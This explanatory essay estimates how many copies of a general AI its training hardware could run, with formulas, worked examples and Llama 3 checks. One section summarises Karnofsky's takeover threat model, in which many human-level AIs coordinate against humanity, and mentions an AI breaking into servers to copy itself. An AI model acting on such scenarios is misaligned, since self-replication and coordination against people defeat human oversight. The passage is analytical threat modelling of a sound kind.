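# How many copies of a general AI its own training hardware can run

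## What is the claim that training hardware can run many copies?

Developers make an AI model once and then use it many times, on the same kinds of chip. To train a model, a developer passes a huge amount of text (or images, or recorded tasks) through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers a little at a time so that its outputs improve. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. When training ends, the developer stops adjusting the weights and starts using the model, which is called inference, or running the model. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and each token it writes requires a new round of calculations with the weights.

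Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication on a chip. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used in the final training run, and the chips that carry out that run are the training cluster. A copy is one running instance of the trained model, and copies are usually counted as instances that work at about the speed of a person. The compute needed to run a copy is a rate, measured in FLOP/s.

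The weights of a trained model are a file, which its holder can copy in moments, but each chip has to be manufactured and costs tens of thousands of dollars. So once the model exists, the number of copies its owner can run depends on how many chips they have. Carl Shulman, a researcher who was then advising the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared AIs with people in a 2023 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that a new chip that receives the file can run an AI as capable as any other, whereas a child has to learn everything from scratch.

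Brain-like AI is a hypothetical general AI that would learn like a human brain and unlike today's language models. It might need only about as much experience as a person gets while growing up, far less than a language model needs.

### The argument

A general AI, for present purposes, is one that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer. Many writers hold that whoever first trains such a system can immediately run a huge number of copies of it. Their reasoning goes like this:

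1. Training a general AI takes far more compute than running one copy of it.
2. The chips that did the training are still there when the training ends.
3. The developer can load the weights onto all of those chips at almost no cost.
4. Therefore the developer can at once run many copies.

Training compute is a total and running compute is a rate, so comparing them has a definite meaning only once we specify how long a copy runs. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made the best-known version of the argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He illustrates the gap between training and running with Microsoft Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. Present-day AI models show a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, reports that developers commonly train frontier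 models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while each instance in use needs only a few dozen. The training hardware could therefore run roughly a thousand instances. Each instance normally serves many users at once, so the number of human-speed copies is a good deal higher.

That evidence comes from models that learn from far more text than any person could read, and it supports the premise for AI of that kind. An AI that learned from as little text as a person does might not show the same gap, and the number of copies depends on whether it would.

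Some critics doubt that the chips would be available. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* asks how a developer would train its next model if its whole cluster were running the current one. It guesses, very roughly by its own account, that an AI company would spend about 60% of its compute on serving customers, 30% on training the next model and 10% on experiments. Copies that do AI research would then compete with experiments for compute, which the article regards as the bottleneck in research. It concludes that a digital researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best humans might not be worth running. This is a good objection to forecasts of what a company will do, but it doesn't refute the claim about capacity, because a company that declines to use its cluster for copies still could. The guessed shares also imply that the company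 has more than three times as many chips as it uses for training, and the 60% serving customers is already running copies. A reader of Cold Takes raised the related worry that a developer who rents its chips may have no money left to run anything after paying for training.

The copying of weights is the least disputed step. It is how companies serve their models today.

### The numbers people give

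Karnofsky's figure is several hundred million copies for about a year each. He takes his inputs from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much compute a transformative AI would need by comparison with brains and other biological systems. He supposes that the AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that one copy runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The rest is division:

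10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 317 million years, which the notes to the Cold Takes post round to 300 million. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for one year each. Karnofsky compares this number with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion, and the copies equal 5–10% of it. They also outnumber the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

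The division is correct, but the result depends on two estimates for a machine that nobody has built. Karnofsky assumes that running the model takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her central estimate and the same training compute, the answer would fall to about 30 million copies. Karnofsky points out that using all of her central assumptions would instead raise his figure, because they also call for much more training. He describes the underlying forecast as a bounding exercise, and he treats it as a single model from a single training run only to keep the example simple. He also allows that the developer might prefer fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, if the total output is at least as great.

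Shulman reached a similar range by starting from the cost of training. He told Patel that a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars implies enough compute to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds, but he gave no derivation for that figure. Elsewhere in the interview, he made a rougher estimate from the tens of millions of advanced GPUs that factories produce each year. If each GPU ran software as efficient as a human mind, he estimated, it could do the work of 40 or more of today's AI researchers and chip designers, partly because it would work all 168 hours of the week and partly because it would match the very best people in the field. This also gives a workforce in the hundreds of millions, but it is based on a year of the world's chip production, not on the developer's own cluster. Shulman also assumes that these minds get the equivalent of a million years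 of education. The training run would be so large far more because of the length of that education than because of the size of each mind.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" can run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. The claim is part of his definition of "powerful AI", which first appeared in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. One million instances at those speeds would do as much thinking in a day as 10 to 100 million human-speed copies, as long as the cluster could run them all at full speed at once. Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software an instance is using, may respond too slowly for the instance to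 benefit from its speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar estimate of "many millions" and perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, in a passage that opens *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how large the first population of general AIs would be.

The estimates cluster between ten million and several hundred million human-speed copies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all assume an AI that takes an immense amount of compute to train, and none covers the case where training takes little.

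### Copies at one time and copy-years

"How many copies" can mean two things. One is the copy count, the number of copies the training cluster can run at the same time. The other is the number of copy-years the training compute could support, where a copy-year is one copy working for one year. Karnofsky's calculation gives copy-years. It is based on the total training compute and the rate at which a running copy uses compute, but not on how long the training took, so it doesn't determine the size of the cluster.

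A very large cluster could perform the same 10³⁰ FLOP in a few months, or a smaller one in years. With Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run each copy, and a cluster that works at the same speed during and after training, the two quantities are as follows.

| Training time | Speed of the cluster | Copies at one time | Copy-years in the training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP/s | 1.3 billion | 320 million |
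| 1 year | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s | 320 million | 320 million |
| 4 years | 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 80 million | 320 million |

The figures agree only when training takes exactly a year. Training faster requires more chips, which can then run more copies at once. A developer who trains slowly on few chips can run only a few copies, even if the total compute is large.

Shulman and Amodei count the copies that hardware can run at once, while Karnofsky's figures are in copy-years. The two are directly comparable only if the training run lasts about a year. At today's scale the mismatch is a factor of a few and doesn't change anyone's conclusion. It matters much more, both to the developer and to everyone else, when the copy-years are few. A cluster whose training run used only 30 copy-years of compute could run one copy if training took 30 years, or about 360 copies if it took a month.

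### Why the number matters

The number of copies matters most obviously because it affects how much work the AIs can do. According to *Counting AGIs*, a hundred million general AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had about 135 million full-time workers in 2024. With only a handful of copies, the world would look almost the same just after general AI was invented as it did before. Karnofsky suggests that a large population of AIs with the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders could end up with a virtual economy at least as big as the human one.

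Epoch AI also argues that output should grow faster than the stock of chips. One training run serves every copy of a model, so a developer can justify spending far more on training it than anybody could spend on educating one person. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. Let *T* be the compute used for training and *I* the compute used for running copies. Epoch AI assumes that doubling *I* doubles output, since it doubles the number of copies. It also assumes that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other, so that cutting *T* by a factor of *x* leaves output unchanged if *I* rises by a factor of *x*ᶜ. (A model with less training can often make up for it by producing many attempts and picking the best.) Output is then proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ. Epoch AI earlier estimated *c* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling both kinds of compute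 quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive.

In a toy economy where AIs make the chips and all output goes into making more, this produces accelerating growth. Epoch AI concedes that the toy economy is unrealistic in several ways, such as assuming that chips never wear out. In practice, training compute and running compute can also be traded off over at most a few orders of magnitude, and past some point more training stops improving performance on a given task. The argument therefore supports increasing returns for only a limited number of doublings. It also leaves out the fall in prices that a large increase in AI output would probably cause.

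Shulman puts most weight on automated research. He cites a study of computing hardware over a period in which computing power per dollar rose about a millionfold, or about twenty doublings, while the labour that went into improving it rose only 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If AIs do the research, each doubling of computing power also roughly doubles the number of researchers, which is far more than the extra labour the next doubling requires. Each doubling can therefore arrive sooner than the last, until some other input runs short. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees would be able to multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that such a workforce could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. In a later interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman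 spoke of going from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to "billions and trillions" on the AI side.

Patel objected to Shulman that a million human researchers include a few hundred geniuses, whereas a million copies of one model are all equally able, so if that level falls short of genius, the quantity might not help much. Shulman answered that adding people to a problem has produced measurable progress in many fields, including solar power and the human genome project, and that a sceptic needs a reason to expect the pattern to break here. His answer is reasonable, but the historical record concerns varied human beings and cannot show what identical workers would add. Shulman uses the count of identical copies for convenience and regards it as a lower bound on what the hardware could do, because a developer with that much hardware would spend part of it on larger, more capable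 models and leave the easy tasks to small ones.

The number of copies matters most to Karnofsky's argument about power. Older accounts of how AI might overpower humanity rely on superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any person's. Karnofsky argues that AIs of merely human ability would be enough if there were a great many of them. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He stipulates that they coordinate against humans and asks what would happen then. Amodei similarly imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, and asks what a national security adviser ought to make of it. That country would be alarming at a fraction of its size because its citizens are so able and so fast. Karnofsky's AIs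 lack those advantages, so a few hundred of them would amount only to a medium-sized company. If there were so few, his post has to rely on a different danger, that one of them breaks into other people's servers and makes more copies of itself there.

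## How is the number of copies calculated?

The number of copies depends on how much experience the AI has in training, how long training takes, and how much more compute it takes to learn from an experience than to process it without learning. Model size largely determines what the hardware costs, but it cancels out of the calculation of the number of copies.

### Deriving the formula

Experience here means the time that one copy, working at human speed, would need to get through everything the model processes in training. Text that the model goes through twice counts twice. If the model processed all this material without learning from it, the compute required would be the experience multiplied by the running cost. Learning makes every step more expensive by some factor, which is the learning overhead. So:

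Training compute = experience × running cost × learning overhead

The training cluster has to do all of that arithmetic within the training time:

Cluster speed = training compute ÷ training time

When training ends, the developer can divide the same speed among copies:

Copy count = cluster speed ÷ running cost

If we substitute the first two equations into the third, the running cost appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, and it cancels:

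Copy count = learning overhead × (experience ÷ training time)

The part in brackets is how many times faster the cluster gets through the experience than a person would. A cluster that gets through 1,000 years of experience in one year is doing the work of 1,000 copies that read side by side and learn as they read. If learning triples the compute needed for each step, the cluster could run 3,000 copies once they no longer have to learn. Lukas Finnveden, who worked at Open Philanthropy, describes the training of language models this way in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). He points out that a large model needs so much data that the developer has to run many copies of it in parallel to finish training in a reasonable time. The hardware to run many copies therefore has to exist before the model does.

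Model size cancels out of the calculation because training compute and the compute needed to run each copy both grow in proportion to it. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data, so a developer who wants to finish in the same time needs ten times as many chips. Running each copy also takes ten times as many chips, so the number of copies stays the same.

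The formula assumes that the chips work as efficiently when they run the model as when they train it. Chips never reach their advertised speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data, and the waiting can be worse in one kind of work than in the other. The full version has a correction for this:

Copy count = learning overhead × (experience ÷ training time) × (efficiency in running ÷ efficiency in training)

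Finnveden assumes 50% efficiency for both training and running the model, which makes the correction equal to 1. In practice, running a model is often less efficient than training it, mainly because of memory limits, so the uncorrected formula tends to overestimate the number of copies.

### Why learning triples the compute

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. To process a token, the program turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies these by the parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Running a copy requires only this computation, called the forward pass.

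During training, the program also compares the model's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the network's layers to find how to change each parameter. This backward pass requires two calculations for every matrix, each as large as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the matrix's parameters, which the program needs to adjust them. The second finds how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which the program needs to continue backwards because the previous layer produced those inputs. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for programmers, derives 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Training therefore takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, so the learning overhead is 3.

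*Transformer Math*, by EleutherAI, an open research group that trains language models, gives the same rule as an equation: training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. It also sets this compute equal to the chips' combined actual speed multiplied by the training time, the second step of the derivation above. EleutherAI says that OpenAI and DeepMind confirmed the equations experimentally in their papers on how performance improves with scale.

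The figure of 6 is an approximation that leaves out the comparisons a transformer makes between tokens, which require substantial arithmetic when the text is very long. But the backward pass for those comparisons also takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the overhead of 3 hardly changes. The overhead does depend on the training method. In reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts at a task and then learns from them. If it learns once from every token, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to write and another 6 to learn from, so the overhead is 4. A brain-like AI might have a quite different overhead.

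### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. To convert tokens into experience, we have to choose how many tokens per second count as human speed. Finnveden notes that people typically read about 300 words a minute and perhaps speak half as fast, or about 7 tokens per second for reading and 3 for speaking. The example uses 10 tokens per second, a little faster than a person reads.

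1. At 10 tokens per second, one copy would need 1.5 trillion seconds, or about 47,500 years, to get through 15 trillion tokens.
2. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
3. The cluster therefore gets through the experience about 174,000 times as fast as one copy would.
4. With a learning overhead of 3, it can run about 520,000 copies.

This calculation doesn't use the number of parameters. The longer route through training compute and cluster speed does use it, and gives the same result for a small model and a large one:

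| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Cluster speed needed to finish in 100 days | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Running cost of one copy | 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| Copy count | 520,000 | 520,000 |

The choice of 10 tokens per second per copy affects the count but not how much work the cluster can do. The hardware in the example can process 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for 520,000 copies at 10 tokens per second or 52,000 copies at 100. Estimates that assume different speeds are comparable only after they are converted to the same speed or to total tokens per second.

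The formula also shows what some well-known estimates assume about experience. Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP of training and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy would, with an overhead of 3, give the AI about 100 million years of experience. Shulman's AIs have the equivalent of a million years of education, which with the same overhead gives 3 million copies if the training takes a year. The developer would have to finish training in about 110 days to reach 10 million copies, and in 11 days to reach 100 million. The top of Shulman's range therefore requires either a very fast training run or more than a million years of experience.

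### Checking the formula against Llama 3

The formula can be checked against an estimate made by a different method. In April 2024, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated how many copies of Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Meta could run on the cluster that trained it. The post multiplies the number of GPUs, about 24,000, by the throughput of one NVIDIA H100, the type of GPU that Meta used, and doesn't use the amount of training data or the training time. It puts the throughput at about 2,000 tokens per second for this model, which gives 48 million tokens per second for the cluster. The post requires each copy to produce 40 tokens per second, so the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The post originally gave 1.6 million, which is the result for 30 tokens per second, and a reader pointed out that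 it had mixed up the two speeds.

To get the same quantity from the formula, we need the training time and the number of tokens. The model card for Llama 3, the document in which Meta describes the model, gives 6.4 million GPU-hours for the 70B version and more than 15 trillion tokens. If 24,000 GPUs worked on it together, they finished in about 267 hours, or 11 days. Then:

3 × 15 trillion tokens ÷ 960,000 seconds ≈ 47 million tokens per second

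This gives 1.17 million copies at 40 tokens per second and 1.56 million at 30. The formula's results differ from the post's by less than 3%.

Such close agreement is partly luck. Based on Meta's GPU-hours, each chip averaged about 270 trillion useful FLOP per second during training. Running the model at devrandom's figure of 2,000 tokens per second takes about 280 trillion. The two rates happen to be nearly equal, and the uncorrected formula assumes that chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it. Meta also reported more than 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for its most efficient set-up, on 16,000 GPUs. At that speed, the whole run would have taken only 4.4 million GPU-hours, and the uncorrected formula would have given about 2,900 tokens per second per GPU. Getting back to 2,000 would then require multiplying by an efficiency correction of 0.7.

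The size of the cluster is less certain. Meta (2024) announced two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each and said it used this design to train Llama 3. In a footnote, devrandom acknowledges that there were two clusters and that Meta was still training a model with about 400 billion parameters. We can't work out from GPU-hours alone how many GPUs worked on the 70B model at once. If there were 16,000, training took about 17 days and the cluster could run about 780,000 copies at 40 tokens per second. In either case, each GPU could run about 49 copies, because that number depends only on the GPU-hours and the number of tokens.

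The smaller version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on a similar amount of text in 1.3 million GPU-hours. On 24,000 GPUs, that would take a little over two days, and the same calculation gives 5.8 million copies at 40 tokens per second. The count is higher than for the large model because the run was shorter, not because the model is smaller. If Meta had spread each run over 100 days, it would have needed about 2,700 GPUs for the large model and 540 for the small one, and each cluster could have run the same number of copies of its model.

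devrandom assumes that a general AI would have about the same ratio of training to running as Llama 3, and concludes that around a million copies would be available as soon as training was complete. This is a compute overhang, a stock of existing chips that could run a new AI as soon as it exists. The check with Meta's figures supports the arithmetic for Llama 3, but it can't show that the ratio carries over to a general AI. devrandom accepts that a change of methods could lead to smaller training clusters and a smaller overhang.

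### Why larger training runs leave more copies

Model size cancels out as long as the amount of training data stays the same, but developers usually train larger models on more data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best way to use a fixed amount of training compute is to keep parameters and text in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This rule is named after their model Chinchilla.

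Finnveden builds this into his calculation. Let *p* be the number of parameters, *m* the number of training tokens per parameter, *k* the FLOP per parameter needed to process one token, and *N* the training time in seconds. The model learns from *mp* tokens, and running it costs *kp* FLOP per token. With an overhead of 3:

Training compute = 3 × *kp* × *mp* = 3*kmp*²

Tokens per second after training = (3*kmp*² ÷ *N*) ÷ *kp* = 3*mp* ÷ *N*

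The second line is the copy-count formula with tokens per second in place of copies and *mp* in place of experience. If the training time and the tokens per parameter stay the same, tokens per second rise in proportion to *p* and training compute rises with the square of *p*, so the number of copies rises with the square root of training compute. In Finnveden's examples, a model with 10¹⁴ parameters, trained for a year on 20 tokens per parameter, leaves a cluster that can process about 200 million tokens per second. With 10¹⁵ parameters, the figure is about 2 billion. The second model takes a hundred times as much compute to train, and its cluster can run ten times as many copies, each of which takes ten times as much compute to run.

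Data on real models suggests the same. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared language models published since 2012 and found that the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the compute for training, though individual models vary a good deal. If inference compute grows with the square root of training compute, so does the number of copies that a cluster can run after a training run of a given length.

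Finnveden uses these equations to estimate the minimum number of AIs the world could run soon after someone trains a human-level one. When he wrote, the world's GPUs and similar chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in total. He supposes that people would want to use at least a quarter of this, 10²¹ FLOP/s, to run human-level AIs. He then considers the largest training run this hardware allows, in which a developer uses all 10²¹ FLOP/s for a year to train a single model. This case gives the lowest number because a smaller training run would produce a smaller model, and the same chips could run more copies of it.

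His inputs are *m* = 20, *N* = 3 × 10⁷ seconds (about a year), and *k* = 4. The last is twice the usual 2 FLOP per parameter, to allow for chips that work at half their advertised speed. The steps are:

1. Training compute is 10²¹ FLOP/s × 3 × 10⁷ seconds = 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
2. Setting this equal to 3*kmp*², which is 240*p*², gives a model with about 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters.
3. Running it costs 4 × 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per token.
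4. Dividing 10²¹ FLOP/s by that cost gives about 23 million tokens per second.

The simple formula gives almost the same answer. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model learns from about 224 trillion tokens, and 3 × 224 trillion ÷ 3 × 10⁷ seconds is 22.4 million tokens per second. The small gap comes from rounding the number of parameters down to 1.1 × 10¹³ before the last step. The post mistakenly prints 1.6 × 10¹³ parameters in the final division, although the 23 million follows from 1.1 × 10¹³. The larger number would come from the second step with *k* = 2, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. Although *k* cancels in the copy-count formula, it matters here because less efficient chips can only train a smaller model in a year, and a smaller model learns from less data. With *k* = 2, the result would be about 32 million tokens per second.

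Finnveden guesses that a well-optimised future model might produce about 50 tokens per second. Dividing the 23 million tokens per second by that speed gives 460,000 streams, which he rounds to 500,000. The best published speed he knew of at the time for a very large model was about 34 tokens per second. In a later review of the post, a reader observed that around 100 had become common for leading models. If each stream ran faster, there would be fewer of them, but the total output would be the same. At the worked example's 10 tokens per second, Finnveden's total would give a little over 2 million copies.

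He describes this as a rough lower bound, and it could be too high or too low. Many of the world's GPUs have too little memory to run such a large model efficiently, and he thinks that a quarter of the total is probably an overestimate. But many chips that are unsuitable for training can still run a finished model. The bound is for the world's hardware, so it applies to a single developer only in the extreme case where that developer trains on all of it.

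Finnveden's main conclusion is that AI will probably have a large effect through a great deal of mediocre or specialised thinking before it is broadly better than human experts. If the world can produce at least 23 million tokens per second from any model it can afford to train, there will be far more tokens per second than there are AI researchers at work. AIs as a group could then outdo the researchers even if a token is worth much less than a second of an expert's thought. He acknowledges that this assumes quantity or speed can make up for lower quality.

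The square-root rule also relies on the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which developers have moved away from. According to Meta, that ratio would give its 8-billion-parameter model about 200 billion tokens, but the model was still improving after 15 trillion. A larger model could have reached the same performance with less training compute, but Meta says developers generally prefer smaller models because they are much cheaper to run. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter model on more than 200 tokens per parameter, over ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

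Training a small model on more data increases the number of copies in two ways, because the developer needs a bigger cluster to finish in the same time and each copy takes up less of it. A developer who followed the Chinchilla ratio with Llama 3 70B's training compute would have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, and the same cluster could have run less than a third as many copies. Villalobos and Atkinson give a more extreme example, in which a developer matches Chinchilla's performance with a model that takes 100 times as much compute to train but a tenth as much to run. If the training time stayed the same, the cluster could run 1,000 times as many copies.

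The rule can also overestimate the number of copies. If developers run out of useful data but keep making models larger, the number of copies stops growing. Finnveden limits his conclusion to the case where there is no large improvement in sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of data. If a model could learn the same skills from a hundredth of the data, and training took as long, the hardware could run only a hundredth as many copies.

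Long tasks might push the amount of experience needed back up. If a model gets feedback only after an hour of work, it may need an hour of experience to learn what a text model learns from one token. Finnveden accounts for this possibility by multiplying the data by the length of the task. For a model with 10¹⁴ parameters, three months of training and hour-long tasks, he gets the equivalent of about a trillion tokens per second. This figure is more an illustration of how strongly the count depends on experience than a forecast, because it assumes that the model needs as many hour-long examples as a text model needs tokens.

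### How long training runs last

The remaining quantity is the training time. For Llama 3 70B, with its 6.4 million GPU-hours and 15 trillion tokens, the copy count at 10 tokens per second varies with training time as follows:

| Training time | GPUs needed | Copy count |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 24,000 | 4.7 million |
| 30 days | 8,900 | 1.7 million |
| 100 days | 2,700 | 520,000 |
| 6 months | 1,500 | 290,000 |
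| 9 months | 970 | 190,000 |

Large training runs usually take between a few weeks and several months. Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training times had grown by about 40% a year. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027 and then stop growing. If we follow the trend back from there, leading models took about three months to train in the spring of 2024 and about six in the spring of 2026.

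Developers have an economic reason to avoid much longer runs. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued that runs of more than 14 or 15 months would achieve less than runs that started later with better chips and algorithms. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Starting later leaves less time to train but buys more computing power for the same money. If hardware improves at a continuous rate *g* per year, the compute available by the deadline is proportional to the length of the run multiplied by e^(*g* × start date). This is greatest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. For hardware alone, they put *g* at about 0.28, which gives a limit of about three and a half years. Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, so their rate of improvement adds to *g* and shortens the limit.

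Epoch AI's newer estimates are that each year hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient. As continuous rates, these are 0.30 and 1.10 per year, which add up to 1.40, and 1 ÷ 1.40 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is about 6 to 14 months.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a project from a 2023 programme in which Epoch AI researchers mentored Harvard students, tested the earlier version of this model on records of past training runs. The longest run in the data took six months, which was within most of the model's limits. But developers did not seem to choose training times the way the model describes. On average they used GPUs that were about two and a half years out of date, and the largest and longest runs did not use newer ones. New chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who delays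 a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. GPUs also keep much of their value after a run ends, so buying many of them for a short run is less wasteful. The project concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers made past decisions, but it finds the limits plausible. It extrapolates that the longest run in 2030 will take about 6.6 months, although Epoch AI's later trend would pass that length well before then.

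Competition is another reason, besides the model, to avoid very long runs. A developer who trained for several years would have to wait that long for a product, while competitors released several generations of theirs. Runs can't be arbitrarily short either, because the steps of training depend on one another, and beyond a certain number of chips, adding more doesn't speed up the work.

For language models, training time can plausibly change the copy count by a factor of about ten, but not a thousand. If Epoch AI is right that training times will soon stop growing, developers who want larger runs will have to get all the extra compute from more or faster chips. A cluster that processes more experience in the same number of months can run more copies after training.

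## What lowers or raises the number for today's language models?

The worked example's count of 520,000 copies assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, and that 10 tokens from the model equal one second of a person's work. Today's models fit neither assumption well. Memory limits cut the number of tokens a cluster can generate by a factor of about 3 to 10, and by more when each copy has a long context. Long reasoning can cut the work done per token by a further factor of 100. Reinforcement learning raises the number of copies because it requires a larger cluster, but probably by no more than a factor of two.

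### Each copy needs its own working memory

Before a transformer writes a token, it compares its current position with every earlier token in its context, which contains its instructions, documents and previous output. To avoid repeating calculations at every step, the program keeps a key-value cache, or KV cache, which stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer of the network. All the copies on a machine can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache because its context contains different text. Each cache grows with every token.

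A blog post, *How fast can an LLM go?*, calculates the size of the cache for a model with about 70 billion parameters. The model has 80 layers, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token, and each number takes one byte. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes per token, or 1.3 GB for a context of 8,192 tokens (about 6,000 words). The chip designer MatX, in *Optimize for inference too, not just training FLOPs* (2025), gives 170 GB for 128 copies of Llama 3 70B with contexts of that length, which is also about 1.3 GB per copy.

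The speed of memory matters as well as its size, because a GPU has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units before it can calculate with them. An H100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second but can move only about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* starts from this thousandfold difference.

The mismatch does little harm in training, because all the text is available from the start and the GPU can load a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. A single copy that is writing can't do this, because it has to finish each token before starting the next. Developers therefore run many copies in step, so that every copy gets a token each time the GPU loads the weights. But each cache is useful to only one copy, and the GPU has to load all the caches at every step. As a result, arithmetic limits training,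 while memory usually limits writing. Reading a prompt is more like training, since all its tokens are available at once.

We can see the effect by putting Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory between them:

1. The weights take 70 GB at one byte each, which leaves 570 GB for caches.
2. That is enough for about 425 copies with 8,192 tokens of context each.
3. At full speed, the GPUs need about 27 milliseconds to read everything in their memory once, so each copy can write about 37 tokens per second.
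4. The total is about 16,000 tokens per second, or 2,000 per GPU.

This happens to equal the throughput behind the earlier count of Llama 3 copies, but it is an upper limit that real software doesn't reach. One programmer who ran the model on eight H100s with standard software and long prompts got about 3,200 tokens per second, or 400 per GPU. The same machine could read about 100,000 tokens per second. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, each cache would take 21 GB, only 27 copies would fit, and the upper limit would fall to about 130 tokens per second per GPU.

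### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who founded a marketplace for computing power, commented on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the post that counted 1.2 million copies of Llama 3. He agreed with its general direction but objected that it treated arithmetic, rather than memory, as the main limit on running a model. In his example, a large model has 1 TB of weights and each copy needs a 1 TB cache. A GPU that can do 1,000 operations in the time it takes to load one byte needs about 1,000 copies running in step to keep its arithmetic units busy. Their caches alone would take 1,000 TB, the memory of 12,500 H100s.

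If the developer has less memory than that, the arithmetic units sit idle. Cannell calculates that if one copy's cache takes up a tenth of the available memory, only about ten copies fit, and the GPUs run at about 1% efficiency at most. He expects the problem to get worse if general AI requires brain-sized models. For a model with 100 trillion parameters, a cache 1% as large as the weights would be about 1 TB, and a million copies would need on the order of 10 million GPUs.

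Another commenter replied that, in practice, models write tokens only about 3 to 10 times less efficiently than they read them, and cited AI companies' prices. OpenAI then charged about three times as much per token written as per token read, and Anthropic five times as much. Cannell answered that these prices average over many customers, most of whom use little context. A model needs almost no cache to answer a question from general knowledge, but a large one for a job that requires a lot of specific background. He thinks this is partly why language models are cheap for tasks that need no preparation and expensive for tasks that a person would have to learn on the job.

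The reply gives the better estimate for ordinary use. MatX puts typical efficiency at about 70% in training and 10% in running, a factor of 7, although the company sells chips designed for this problem. The price gap has also lasted. In early 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens that Claude Opus 4.6 read and $25 per million that it wrote, according to the programmer Simon Willison. But Cannell is right that the factor depends on the length of the context, and a copy doing a person's job would need a long one. Some companies charge 50% more above 200,000 tokens because of the cost of moving data, according to *token economics* (2026), notes on a lecture that year by MatX's chief executive, Reiner Pope.

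### What newer hardware and models change

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the newest widely installed NVIDIA GPUs could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Kimi uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. This reduces the compute needed for both training and running the model, so the saving cancels in the copy-count formula, but the hardware still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

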